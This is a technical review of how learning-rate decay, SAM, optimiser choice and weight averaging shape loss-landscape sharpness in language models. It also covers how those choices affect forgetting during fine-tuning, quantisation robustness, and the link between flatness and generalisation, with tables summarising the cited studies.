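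Dremov and colleagues also plotted the loss over a plane. One axis ran from the start of the cooldown to its end, and the other followed ten ordinary optimiser steps. At the start of the cooldown, the plot showed a valley along the first axis, with the optimiser's steps pointing almost straight across it. By the end, it showed only a basin. This is the most direct picture of the river valley in a language model, although a plane through two chosen directions can miss much of the loss's shape in other directions.

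A network does not seem to get stuck where a short decay leaves it. Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, lowered the learning rate to finish a checkpoint at 50 billion tokens, and then immediately resumed training at the high rate. They did the same at 100 billion tokens and stopped at 200 billion. Each checkpoint's validation loss was within 0.006 of that of a run with a cosine schedule planned for the same length.

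Long decays did more harm than short ones. In models with 0.6 billion parameters, two consecutive cosine cycles ended 0.04 behind the schedule with short decays. Wen and colleagues suspect that too much time at a low rate damages a model's ability to keep learning, but they do not say what the damage is.

### Whether sharpness rises or falls

Stability theory predicts that lowering the learning rate lets a network enter sharper regions. Belloni and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during the decay, and it tended to rise in both of their networks. They also found more curvature along the main direction of movement just after the decay began than along the main direction just before it. As the steps shrink, training apparently starts to descend slopes it had previously bounced across.

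Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measured curvature after rescaling each parameter as Adam does. Adam becomes unstable when this rescaled curvature exceeds a limit, which is about 38/η at β₁ = 0.9 with little weight decay. In small GPT-style models trained with WSD, the rescaled curvature fell during warmup, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant and rose during the decay. It can also rise without any change in the loss surface if Adam's denominators shrink. Belloni and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian, so this explanation does not apply to their result.

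Computing eigenvalues for very large models is impractical, so Kalra and colleagues devised a measure that needs less computation. They take the optimiser's next update and search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which it would increase the loss. They call 2/η_c the critical sharpness, and finding it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic surface, it is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted most heavily towards directions in which the gradient is largest. It can therefore rise either because the surface gets sharper or because the updates shift towards directions of higher curvature.

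In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of this time, so we cannot tell from these checkpoints how much of the rise came from the lower rate and how much from longer training. Mid-training also changed the data, which may have contributed.

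*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from sharp regions to flat ones in models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The largest eigenvalue fell steeply near the start of training, where Kalra and colleagues also saw a fall, so this finding does not contradict theirs.

In the later part of training, Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and varied the batch size. They measured how quickly the loss rose along a random direction, which reflects average curvature but is a poor measure of curvature in the sharpest direction. Small batches led to wider but shallower basins than large batches did.

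| Study | Measure | Phase | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belloni and colleagues | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Decay | Rises |
| Kalra and colleagues, small models | Largest eigenvalue after Adam's rescaling | Constant rate, then decay | Steady, then rises |
| Kalra and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B | Critical sharpness | Start, then the long fall in the rate | Falls, then rises |
| Zhou and colleagues | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Start | Falls |
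| Zhou and colleagues | Loss along a random direction | Late, constant rate | Wider with small batches |

Both studies that measured sharpness during a WSD decay found that it rose. The models were small, except for OLMo-2, and Belloni and colleagues report their values only in plots.

### Less noise or smaller steps

Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise in each update, but it also shortens every step and raises the limit on sharpness. Zhou and colleagues separated some of these effects by comparing three changes made at the same point in training. They either cut the rate 16-fold, raised the batch size 16-fold, or cut the rate and raised the batch size fourfold each. All three changes divide η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, by 16, and the three loss curves were nearly identical. Cutting the rate only fourfold gave a noticeably different curve.

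The two-direction model predicts this. If single examples have gradient noise of variance s², a batch has variance s²/B, and the bouncing adds about ηs²/(4B) to the loss. The result also suggests that the drop in loss does not depend on a higher limit on sharpness. Cutting the rate 16-fold raises gradient descent's limit of 2/η by the same factor, but a larger batch leaves it unchanged. A larger batch does relax the additional limit imposed by noise, so sharpness could still rise somewhat. Measuring the largest eigenvalue at the end of both runs would show whether they also reach the same sharpness.

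In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size at different times. Runs with the same final batch size eventually followed the same loss curve, regardless of when the increase came. With a fixed amount of data, a late increase worked best, because small batches make more progress per token until then. The noise level earlier in training had little lasting effect on validation loss, though the models could still differ in ways that the loss does not measure.

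Their theory gives one reason why lower loss and higher sharpness might arrive together. In a simplified model of training, the network tends to settle where

F = L + ½τ ln det H

is lowest. Here τ is proportional to η/B, and det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but a product of eigenvalues 7.4 times as large, so that ln det H is higher by 2. The two regions are equally attractive at τ = 0.01. With more noise the network favours the flatter region, and with less noise it favours the deeper one.

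This formula describes a network that has had time to settle between separate basins, but crossing a barrier at a low learning rate can take far longer than any decay phase. In *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, Liu and Hu (2025) derive a similar formula for movement along a continuous valley floor, which fits the decay phase better because the network has no barrier to cross. But they also assume equal noise in every direction, and they note that few experiments have tested their analysis on full-scale language models.

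### Switching from Muon to AdamW near the end

Smaller steps may also explain much of the gain from switching a 250-million-parameter model from Muon to AdamW in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*. In the 15,000-step runs, every switch gave a lower validation loss than keeping Muon, and later switches generally gave lower losses than earlier ones.

In those runs, Muon had a fixed learning rate of 0.005 and AdamW a fixed rate of 0.00005. The two rates are not directly comparable, but the change in step size can be estimated roughly. Muon's update for a square matrix with 1,000 rows has entries of typical size 1/√1,000, so each step moves a weight by about 0.00016. AdamW moves it by at most roughly 0.00005 per step.

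AdamW's steps also shrink when gradients differ between successive batches. If the gradients were pure noise, its running average at β₁ = 0.9 would cancel most of the noise, leaving a typical step of about 0.23η. Muon rescales its combined update to full size however much the gradients differ. On these assumptions, the switch from Muon to AdamW made the steps between 3 and 14 times smaller. Under the river-valley account, that alone would lower the loss.

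The 20,000-step runs are a better test because the Muon baselines included several schedules with a falling learning rate. Switching at step 17,000 or 18,000 still gave the lowest validation loss, while switching at step 19,000 left too little time. The differences in training loss were modest, so the validation result could reflect a real difference between the solutions.

But other things changed along with the optimiser. AdamW ran without weight decay, while the default was 0.1. The researchers tried several schedules for AdamW and reported the best one for each switching time. They also used 1,024 extra batches to prepare AdamW's running averages before the switch. The Muon baselines used linear, cosine and related schedules, but none held Muon's learning rate constant up to the switching point and then lowered it over the same final steps. The main runs used a single seed.

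A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that AdamW is not essential. A two-layer network learning handwritten digits stopped oscillating after a switch from Muon to Adam, and switching to gradient descent with momentum had a similar effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tuned grid, more Muon in the second stage lowered the loss, which is also evidence against AdamW having a special role late in training. Smaller steps are therefore enough to explain the 15,000-step result, but AdamW's contribution in the longer runs is still uncertain.

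### Averaging weights instead of lowering the rate

If learning rate decay works mainly by stopping the weights from bouncing around, averaging the weights should have much the same effect without changing the training. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights at intervals late in a run and takes the mean of each parameter. Other versions keep a running average throughout training, or merge the weights from several separate decays.

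Suppose training in the two-direction model stays at a learning rate of 0.01 for all 700 steps, and we average the weights from the last 200. The bounces to either side largely cancel, so the loss from bouncing falls from 0.105 to about 0.010. The average position along the floor corresponds to step 600, which contributes −0.060 to the loss. The total is −0.050, slightly better than the −0.040 from decay, because training never slowed down. This works because the floor is straight. If the floor curved, the averaged weights would lie on one of the walls.

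Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constant learning rate with suitable weight averaging did better than a cosine schedule. They also cite work in which averaging helped in the earlier part of cosine runs, when the rate was still high. Averaging needs extra memory to hold a second set of weights.

*Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies schedule-free AdamW, which builds averaging into the optimiser's update. The paper reports that this optimiser follows the river effectively without a decay phase or a separate average. This makes it convenient when the length of a run isn't known in advance.

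Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the four final models. The average beat the individual models for every cooldown shape. The best averages came from shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer, whose individual models scatter more. One would expect this if averaging removes the scatter and keeps the progress. However, a single run of 52,800 steps, with the same total computation and data, did better than any of the averages.

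### Lower loss in sharper regions

Using SAM late in training lowered both test error and sharpness in the small image networks. In a language model, however, validation loss improves while sharpness rises as the learning rate is lowered. Sharpness therefore does not reliably show which of two checkpoints predicts better, even within one run.

The contrast may come partly from the data. A language model that sees each text about once has little chance to memorise it, so its training and validation losses stay close together. Lowering the validation loss then depends mostly on lowering the training loss, and flatness can help only a little by narrowing the gap between the two. An image network that has already fitted every training image, however, can improve only on new images.

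Observing a decay run cannot show whether the rise in sharpness helps to lower the loss or only accompanies it, because the learning rate, the noise, the permitted sharpness and the distance from the valley floor all change over the same steps. The network might need to enter a sharper region to reach a lower loss. Alternatively, the valley floor might already have been sharper than the walls, and the network would then measure as sharper only because it had settled there.

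Averaging could help separate these cases. If the average of several constant-rate checkpoints is already as sharp as the decayed model, the decay did not need to move the network into a new region. Another test would be to use SAM to keep sharpness low during the decay. Mastromichalakis's single GPT-2 run with late SAM reached a slightly lower loss, which is weak evidence that a large rise in sharpness is unnecessary.

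Validation loss may also be the wrong criterion for choosing a model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when pretrained without decay, even though decay can give better results before fine-tuning.

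## Tests of what late choices do to fine-tuning and compression

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as answers to instructions. They may also compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits. Both steps change the weights and can damage abilities the model already had. Researchers call this damage forgetting. Two models with the same validation loss can forget different amounts, so late choices in pretraining could matter even when they barely change that loss.

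### When more pretraining gives a worse fine-tuned model

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning on conversations, those that had seen more than about 2.5 trillion tokens did worse than earlier ones. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions, which made it roughly as good as a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues called this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were small.

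The same tests showed no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. The smaller model had passed 2,500 tokens per parameter when its decline began, so the larger models may not have trained for long enough to show it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, far below either figure.

The learning rate fell throughout the OLMo-1B run, so later checkpoints had both more training data and a lower learning rate. To separate these effects, Springer and colleagues trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. More pretraining still improved the noisy models up to a point, because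 the models improved faster than they became fragile, but past that point it made them worse.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. In models with 30 million parameters, the pattern partly remained when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each model and task. Longer pretraining eventually made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and worse at the fine-tuning task itself for two.

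Their theory explains this with a two-layer linear network that learns the components of a task one at a time, largest first. Learning a component of size σ lowers the loss by σ². But it also makes the loss depend on more weights, and noise in those weights raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a component of size 1 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, while learning one of size 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The theory uses infinitely small steps and has no learning rate to lower, so in this model the harm comes only from the length of training.

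### Estimating how much a model forgets

A simple estimate connects forgetting to sharpness. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and let H be the Hessian of the pretraining loss before fine-tuning. If the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero at that point, the loss rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ. Forgetting is therefore half the squared distance moved, times the curvature in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times as much forgetting.

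In the uv model, the sharpness is 4.25 at (2, ½) and 2 at (1, 1). A move of length 0.1 in the sharpest direction should raise the loss by 0.021 at the first point and 0.010 at the second, and the exact increases are 0.022 and 0.011. A move of the same length along the curve of minima raises the loss by almost nothing. High sharpness therefore does harm only if the later change has a component in a sharp direction.

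Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared this estimate with what happened when they fine-tuned 60-million-parameter models on computer code. The estimate was usually too high. It was close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small, but much too high when that rate was large or the model had trained on a lot of data, the cases where forgetting was worst. It still ranked the models sensibly, because those that forgot less also had lower curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved them.

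Nobody knows that direction during pretraining. SAM and high learning rates limit curvature in other directions, such as the sharpest one, so experiments have to test whether this also protects a model during fine-tuning.

### More data or a lower learning rate

Compression experiments help separate the effect of more data from that of a lower learning rate. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 if each weight gets 4 bits). This moves the weights a short distance and usually raises the loss. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the relative rise in loss at hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models.

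SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its quantisation error rose early in training, stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the decay began. In the OLMo-2 models, the error rose gradually during a slow cosine decay and then steeply during a short linear one.

Earlier studies had concluded that models become harder to quantise as they train on more data. To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens, and started extra learning-rate decays at points between 12 and 82 billion tokens. The quantisation error jumped during every decay and ended at a similar level each time. More data alone had little effect on the error in this model, but in a model with 70 million parameters the error did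 grow slowly with more data.

This result makes the learning rate a likely cause of part of catastrophic overtraining too. The learning rate may also have affected comparisons meant to vary only the amount of data. Watts and colleagues chose the peak learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss for each length of run. For models with 60 million parameters, that rate was 0.001 at 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 at 192 billion. The AdamW models trained on more data forgot more, but Watts and colleagues also found that lower peak rates increase forgetting, so the extra data may not explain all of the difference.

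In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for a similar jump in forgetting. They estimated sharpness by adding tiny random changes to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. This estimate closely followed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in a model small enough for them to compute it. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the decay. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting rose suddenly at the same point.

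However, Rofin and colleagues could not reproduce the rise in sharpness in their own training runs. They took a late SmolLM3 checkpoint and trained two copies for 2,000 more steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one and lowering it to zero over the last 1,000 steps in the other. Sharpness was about the same in both copies and fell slightly. They suggest that the change to a different training dataset may have disturbed the result, or that the run was too short. The decay covered about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly 1 trillion in SmolLM3's original decay.

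The failed run is therefore weak evidence against the claim that decay raises sharpness, though it suggests that the rise is not immediate. Stability theory allows for a delay, because progressive sharpening takes time. If the model had looked sharper only because it had settled onto a sharper valley floor, we would expect at least some rise within 1,000 steps.

### Shorter decays and higher learning rates

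If decay makes a model fragile, a shorter decay should reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues tested this as part of a study with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned models with 20, 60 or 150 million parameters on code, mathematics, instructions and texts about music.

A fine-tuned model can forget little only because it has learned little. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model at many learning rates and compared runs that reached the same loss on the new data. The comparison shows the least forgetting possible for each pretrained model at a given loss.

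For a model with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, a decay over the last 20% of steps gave the lowest pretraining loss. A 5% decay gave the best model after fine-tuning on code. It was the shortest decay tested, so an even shorter one might work better. For quantisation, a 10% decay was better than a 20% one. Choosing the decay length by pretraining loss would therefore have given a worse starting point for both fine-tuning and quantisation.

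Raising the peak learning rate had a similar effect. Damage from 4-bit quantisation was lowest at a peak of 0.003, ten times the value that gave the best pretraining loss. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found cases where two learning rates looked equally promising during pretraining, but the lower one led to a larger quantisation error.

These models were trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, more than most models are, so the effects are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary run.

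### SAM during the decay

Using SAM for all of pretraining reduced forgetting much more. In the 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, when compared at the same loss on code. SAM helped least when the models were fine-tuned on instruction data, perhaps because that data is more like the pretraining data.

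Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. They matched the loss to check whether SAM helped only by slowing training, since its pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. The comparison is close to a strict test of implicit bias, but it does not test using SAM only late in training, because SAM ran from the beginning.

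The next experiment used AdamW until the learning rate began to fall, then SAM for the decay, which was the last 10% of steps. The resulting models forgot less after fine-tuning on code than models trained with AdamW throughout, and quantisation damaged them less. Using SAM only during the decay gave much of the benefit of using it throughout, and added about 10% to the compute instead of 100%.

The study did not test the reverse order, with SAM up to the decay and AdamW during it, so it does not show that SAM has to come last. Zhou and colleagues did show this for small image classifiers.

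In a larger test, Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained two copies of it, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. Mid-training is a shorter period of training on selected data before fine-tuning. Each copy trained on 50 billion more tokens while the learning rate fell, so SAM was used for only about 1.2% of all the tokens its copy was trained on.

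Before fine-tuning, the AdamW model averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM model 42.9. The researchers fine-tuned both models to a similar loss on each new dataset and measured how far the benchmark average dropped below 43.2. The SAM model's drop was 31% smaller after fine-tuning on MetaMath and 22% smaller after StackMathQA, which are both collections of mathematics problems, and 35% smaller after the instruction dataset Tülu-3.

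The paper contradicts itself about the fourth dataset, MusicPile. The results section reports that SAM made the model more robust on all four datasets, but the conclusion states that forgetting did not improve on MusicPile. The conclusion is more likely to be right, because the paper gives percentages for the other three datasets but not for MusicPile. If so, the result is harder to explain, because MusicPile was among the datasets on which SAM helped the small models most.

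Quantising the weights to 4 bits lowered the AdamW model's benchmark average by 4.3 points. The quantised SAM model scored 2.6 points below the AdamW model's original average, a 40% smaller loss. But most of the difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average loss was 2.3 points for the AdamW model and 1.9 for the SAM model, a difference of only 17%.

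Late SAM therefore seems to help at this size, and it adds little to the total compute used in training. How much it helps is less certain, because there was only one mid-training run per optimiser and the 40% figure depends heavily on a single benchmark.

### Pretraining without any decay

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* pre-trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, comparing a constant learning rate with six schedules that lowered the rate either to zero or to a tenth of its peak. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on instructions, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each.

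Before fine-tuning, the models without decay had a validation loss 0.071 higher than the best decayed model at 1 billion parameters and 0.127 higher at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, they scored higher than the best decayed model on average across three benchmarks, by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively.

The difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much by itself, because the six decayed models of that size differed from one another by up to 0.9 points. In a separate study that used 1.2-billion-parameter models and other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points across repeated fine-tuning runs. Even a difference of 1.1 points could therefore be partly due to chance.

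The evidence that the constant rate does better is stronger than the evidence for how much better. In four more comparisons, which added mid-training, longer pretraining on 2 trillion tokens, or both, the constant rate beat the best decayed schedule by 0.7 to 1.4 points. It came first in all six of the study's comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

The mid-training experiments also include the cleanest test of a late choice. Some models were pretrained at a constant learning rate and differed only in whether the rate fell to zero during mid-training. The table shows the effect of keeping it constant.

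| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.102 | −2.1 | +2.5 |
| 1 billion parameters, longer training | +0.055 | +1.3 | +1.9 |

At 8 billion parameters, the decayed model was 2.1 points ahead before fine-tuning and 2.5 points behind afterwards. The two models had the same kind of pretraining, so a choice made only during mid-training caused the reversal.

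The researchers attribute this to sharpness, which they measured as the trace of the Hessian. The decayed 1-billion-parameter models were two to three times as sharp as the model without decay. This comparison is better evidence than the SmolLM3 checkpoints that decay raises sharpness, because the constant and warmup-stable-decay schedules are identical until the decay begins.

The link between sharpness and the final scores is weaker. Across the seven 1-billion-parameter schedules, the correlation between sharpness before fine-tuning and the score afterwards was −0.709. The scores spanned only 1.2 points, and seven unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

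The river-valley account suggests another explanation, which does not depend on sharpness. In this account, a model trained without decay is still bouncing between the valley walls when pretraining ends. Fine-tuning uses smaller steps, so it may let the model settle and gain some of the improvement that decay would have brought, while an already decayed model has less left to gain. A test would be to train the undecayed model briefly on ordinary pretraining text at a lower learning rate before fine-tuning it. Its advantage should survive if settling is the whole explanation, and shrink if the decay itself does harm.

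### Quantisation after later stages of training

A model's resistance to quantisation also keeps changing after pretraining. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that, in SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantisation, and mid-training on reasoning then increased it greatly. Fine-tuning on instructions and on human preferences reduced it again. The damage measured at the end of pretraining is therefore a poor guide to how well the finished model will quantise.

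Averaging weights also reduced the damage from quantisation. The developers of OLMo-2 ran the final decay several times on differently ordered data and averaged the resulting models. The average had a lower quantisation error than any of the individual models. The released SmolLM3 is also an average, weighted 0.9 on the preference-tuned model and 0.1 on a mid-training checkpoint, and quantisation damaged it less than either of them. Averaging may therefore recover some of the robustness that a model loses during decay, while keeping the lower loss that decay produces.

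### The learning rate during fine-tuning

The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1 billion parameters at several constant learning rates and compared the runs at equal training loss on the new data. The models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had changed more. Since the training loss was the same, these differences reflect an implicit bias of the learning rate.

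To find the cause, the researchers took measurements along individual steps. The change in the representations grew in proportion to the step's length, but the improvement in loss levelled off. On a quadratic loss, half the ideal step gives three-quarters of the possible improvement with half the change in the representations. Small steps therefore reach a given loss with less change to the rest of the model.

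Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate. In a sharper region, a step of the same length comes closer to overshooting and so improves the model less. A developer with a sharp model can partly compensate by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, but Springer and colleagues found that this sometimes leaves the model worse at the new task. Rofin and colleagues compared training losses, so their results do not show which learning rate gives the best balance.

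### Changing optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning

If each optimiser leaves a network in a region that suits that optimiser, fine-tuning with a different one might do extra damage. Some earlier studies reported such damage. Zhao and colleagues tested for it with their mixtures of AdamW and Muon, and found little sign of it in the final scores. The table shows the four combinations that used only AdamW or only Muon at each stage, for models pretrained on about 24 billion tokens. Forgetting is the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on instructions.

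| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Average of six benchmarks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 | 0.49 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 | 0.73 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 | 0.36 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 | 0.38 |

Using Muon in either stage raised the benchmark average by 1.2 to 1.8 points, and the gains from the two stages were nearly additive. The gain from using the same optimiser in both stages was small, about the size of the differences between seeds, and inconsistent across the full grid of mixtures.

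Forgetting did depend on the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised it by 0.24 in models pretrained with AdamW, but by only 0.02 in models pretrained with Muon. All these measurements used a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0004, although the models pretrained with Muon scored best at 0.0008. Tuning the learning rate had removed the disadvantage of mismatched optimisers in continued pretraining, but the researchers did not repeat the forgetting comparison at tuned rates.

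These results do not conflict with the studies of decay and SAM. Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their pretraining runs, so they did not test whether the decay makes a model fragile. As in those studies, the way a model was pretrained affected how much fine-tuning damaged it.

They do show that forgetting is an imperfect guide to the quality of the finished model. For the models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon caused the most forgetting in the table but still gave a better benchmark average than fine-tuning with AdamW. Watts and colleagues measured forgetting the same way in their small models, so an 80% reduction in forgetting need not make a model much more useful. Their OLMo-2-1B results are more informative about usefulness because they use benchmarks.

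In the grid, changing the optimiser for fine-tuning mattered about as much as changing it for pretraining, although fine-tuning was much shorter. In the runs with 193 billion tokens of pretraining, the pretraining optimiser had mattered more.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW. Muon gave the higher average in five of the six. It led by 3.0 points for Llama-2-7B, the oldest model, but by less than 1 point for the Qwen models, except Qwen3-8B, for which AdamW was slightly ahead.

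Many developers now follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, AdamW and Muon performed about equally well. It raised the pretraining loss of their own models by no more than about 0.04, far less than the 0.36 to 0.73 that instruction fine-tuning added in the smaller-data models. A sharp pretrained model may therefore be less of a problem for reinforcement learning, but Watts and colleagues did not test whether late SAM affects it.

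## Comparisons of flatness with generalisation, and rival explanations

Using SAM late in training made small image networks both flatter and more accurate. The flatness may have caused the gain in accuracy, or SAM may have changed something else that improved accuracy and increased flatness as a side effect.

The usual argument for flat minima assumes that the loss on new data has nearly the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. If the shift is 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, the trained network's loss on new data is 0.5 above its minimum. With a curvature of 2, it is 0.01 above.

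### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a network's sharpness can change while its predictions stay the same. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every first-layer weight by 10 makes that layer's outputs ten times as large. Dividing every second-layer weight by 10 cancels the change exactly, so the network computes the same function and does equally well on new data.

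The change divides the curvature along the first-layer weights by 100 and multiplies the curvature along the second-layer weights by 100. In the uv model, it moves the parameters (u, v) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The curvature along u falls from 1 to 0.01, the curvature along v rises from 1 to 100, and the sharpness rises from 2 to 100.01.

Increasing the factor can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. Some researchers instead measure flatness by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network unless one layer is all zeros, so it cannot be used to rank minima.

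The argument proves that very sharp networks can generalise well, but not that training produces such lopsided networks. Sharpness could therefore still predict accuracy among the networks people actually train.

Ordinary sharpness is also still the right measure of stability. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent would stay near (1, 1) but leave (10, 0.1). A measure can therefore predict where an optimiser settles but predict generalisation poorly.

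### Sharpness relative to the size of the weights

*ASAM* (2021) answered the objection with adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. For small movements, this means multiplying the Hessian's entry for parameters i and j by |θᵢ||θⱼ|. In the uv model, every entry becomes 1 wherever uv = 1, so adaptive sharpness is the same along the whole curve. The paper reports that adaptive sharpness follows the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, more closely than ordinary sharpness.

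*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) proves that adaptive sharpness sets an upper limit on how strongly a network's outputs react to changes in its inputs. One way to interpret a low value, therefore, is as a guarantee of a kind of smoothness, which helps only if the right answers also change smoothly with the inputs.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. With one weight w, an input of 1 and logistic loss, doubling w from 5 to 10 cuts the rescaled curvature from 0.17 to 0.005 without changing any classification. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured sharpness both with and without first scaling the outputs to a standard size.

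A mathematical bound also connects flatness with generalisation, but it is too loose to settle the question. The inventors of SAM proved it, and *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates it. Under a mild condition, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the solution, plus a term of roughly

√(k ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) / n),

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. For 11 million parameters and 50,000 images, this term is about 15 even if the logarithm is only 1. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

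### How well sharpness predicts test error

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites an early comparison of more than 40 measures, from 2019, in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalisation. That comparison used small image datasets and networks without ResNet-style skip connections.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent models. These included CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions, and BERT, an older language model. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower one.

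| Models | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Regularisation, augmentation, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length, augmentation and others | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on a language task | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
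| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Same as the ResNets | No strong positive correlation, −0.68 without output scaling |

The BERT models' error rates on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness gave almost no indication of which models would fail.

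For the CIFAR-10 models, the researchers trained 200 networks of each type and kept only those with at most 1% training error, because sharpness measures curvature properly only near a minimum. So the weak correlations do not come only from measuring models that had not finished training.

The ResNets showed a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation among models trained with the same augmentation. Late-SAM experiments resemble one of these groups, because their runs share the same data, augmentation and architecture. The weak correlations across groups therefore do not contradict the late-SAM results. But models within a group still differed in learning rate and SAM radius, which can affect accuracy other than through sharpness.

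The CLIP models show how comparing flatness with generalisation can mislead. Fine-tuning at higher learning rates made the models flatter, but the flatter models did worse on unusual images such as sketches. The harm probably came from the high learning rate, which also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger pre-training dataset.

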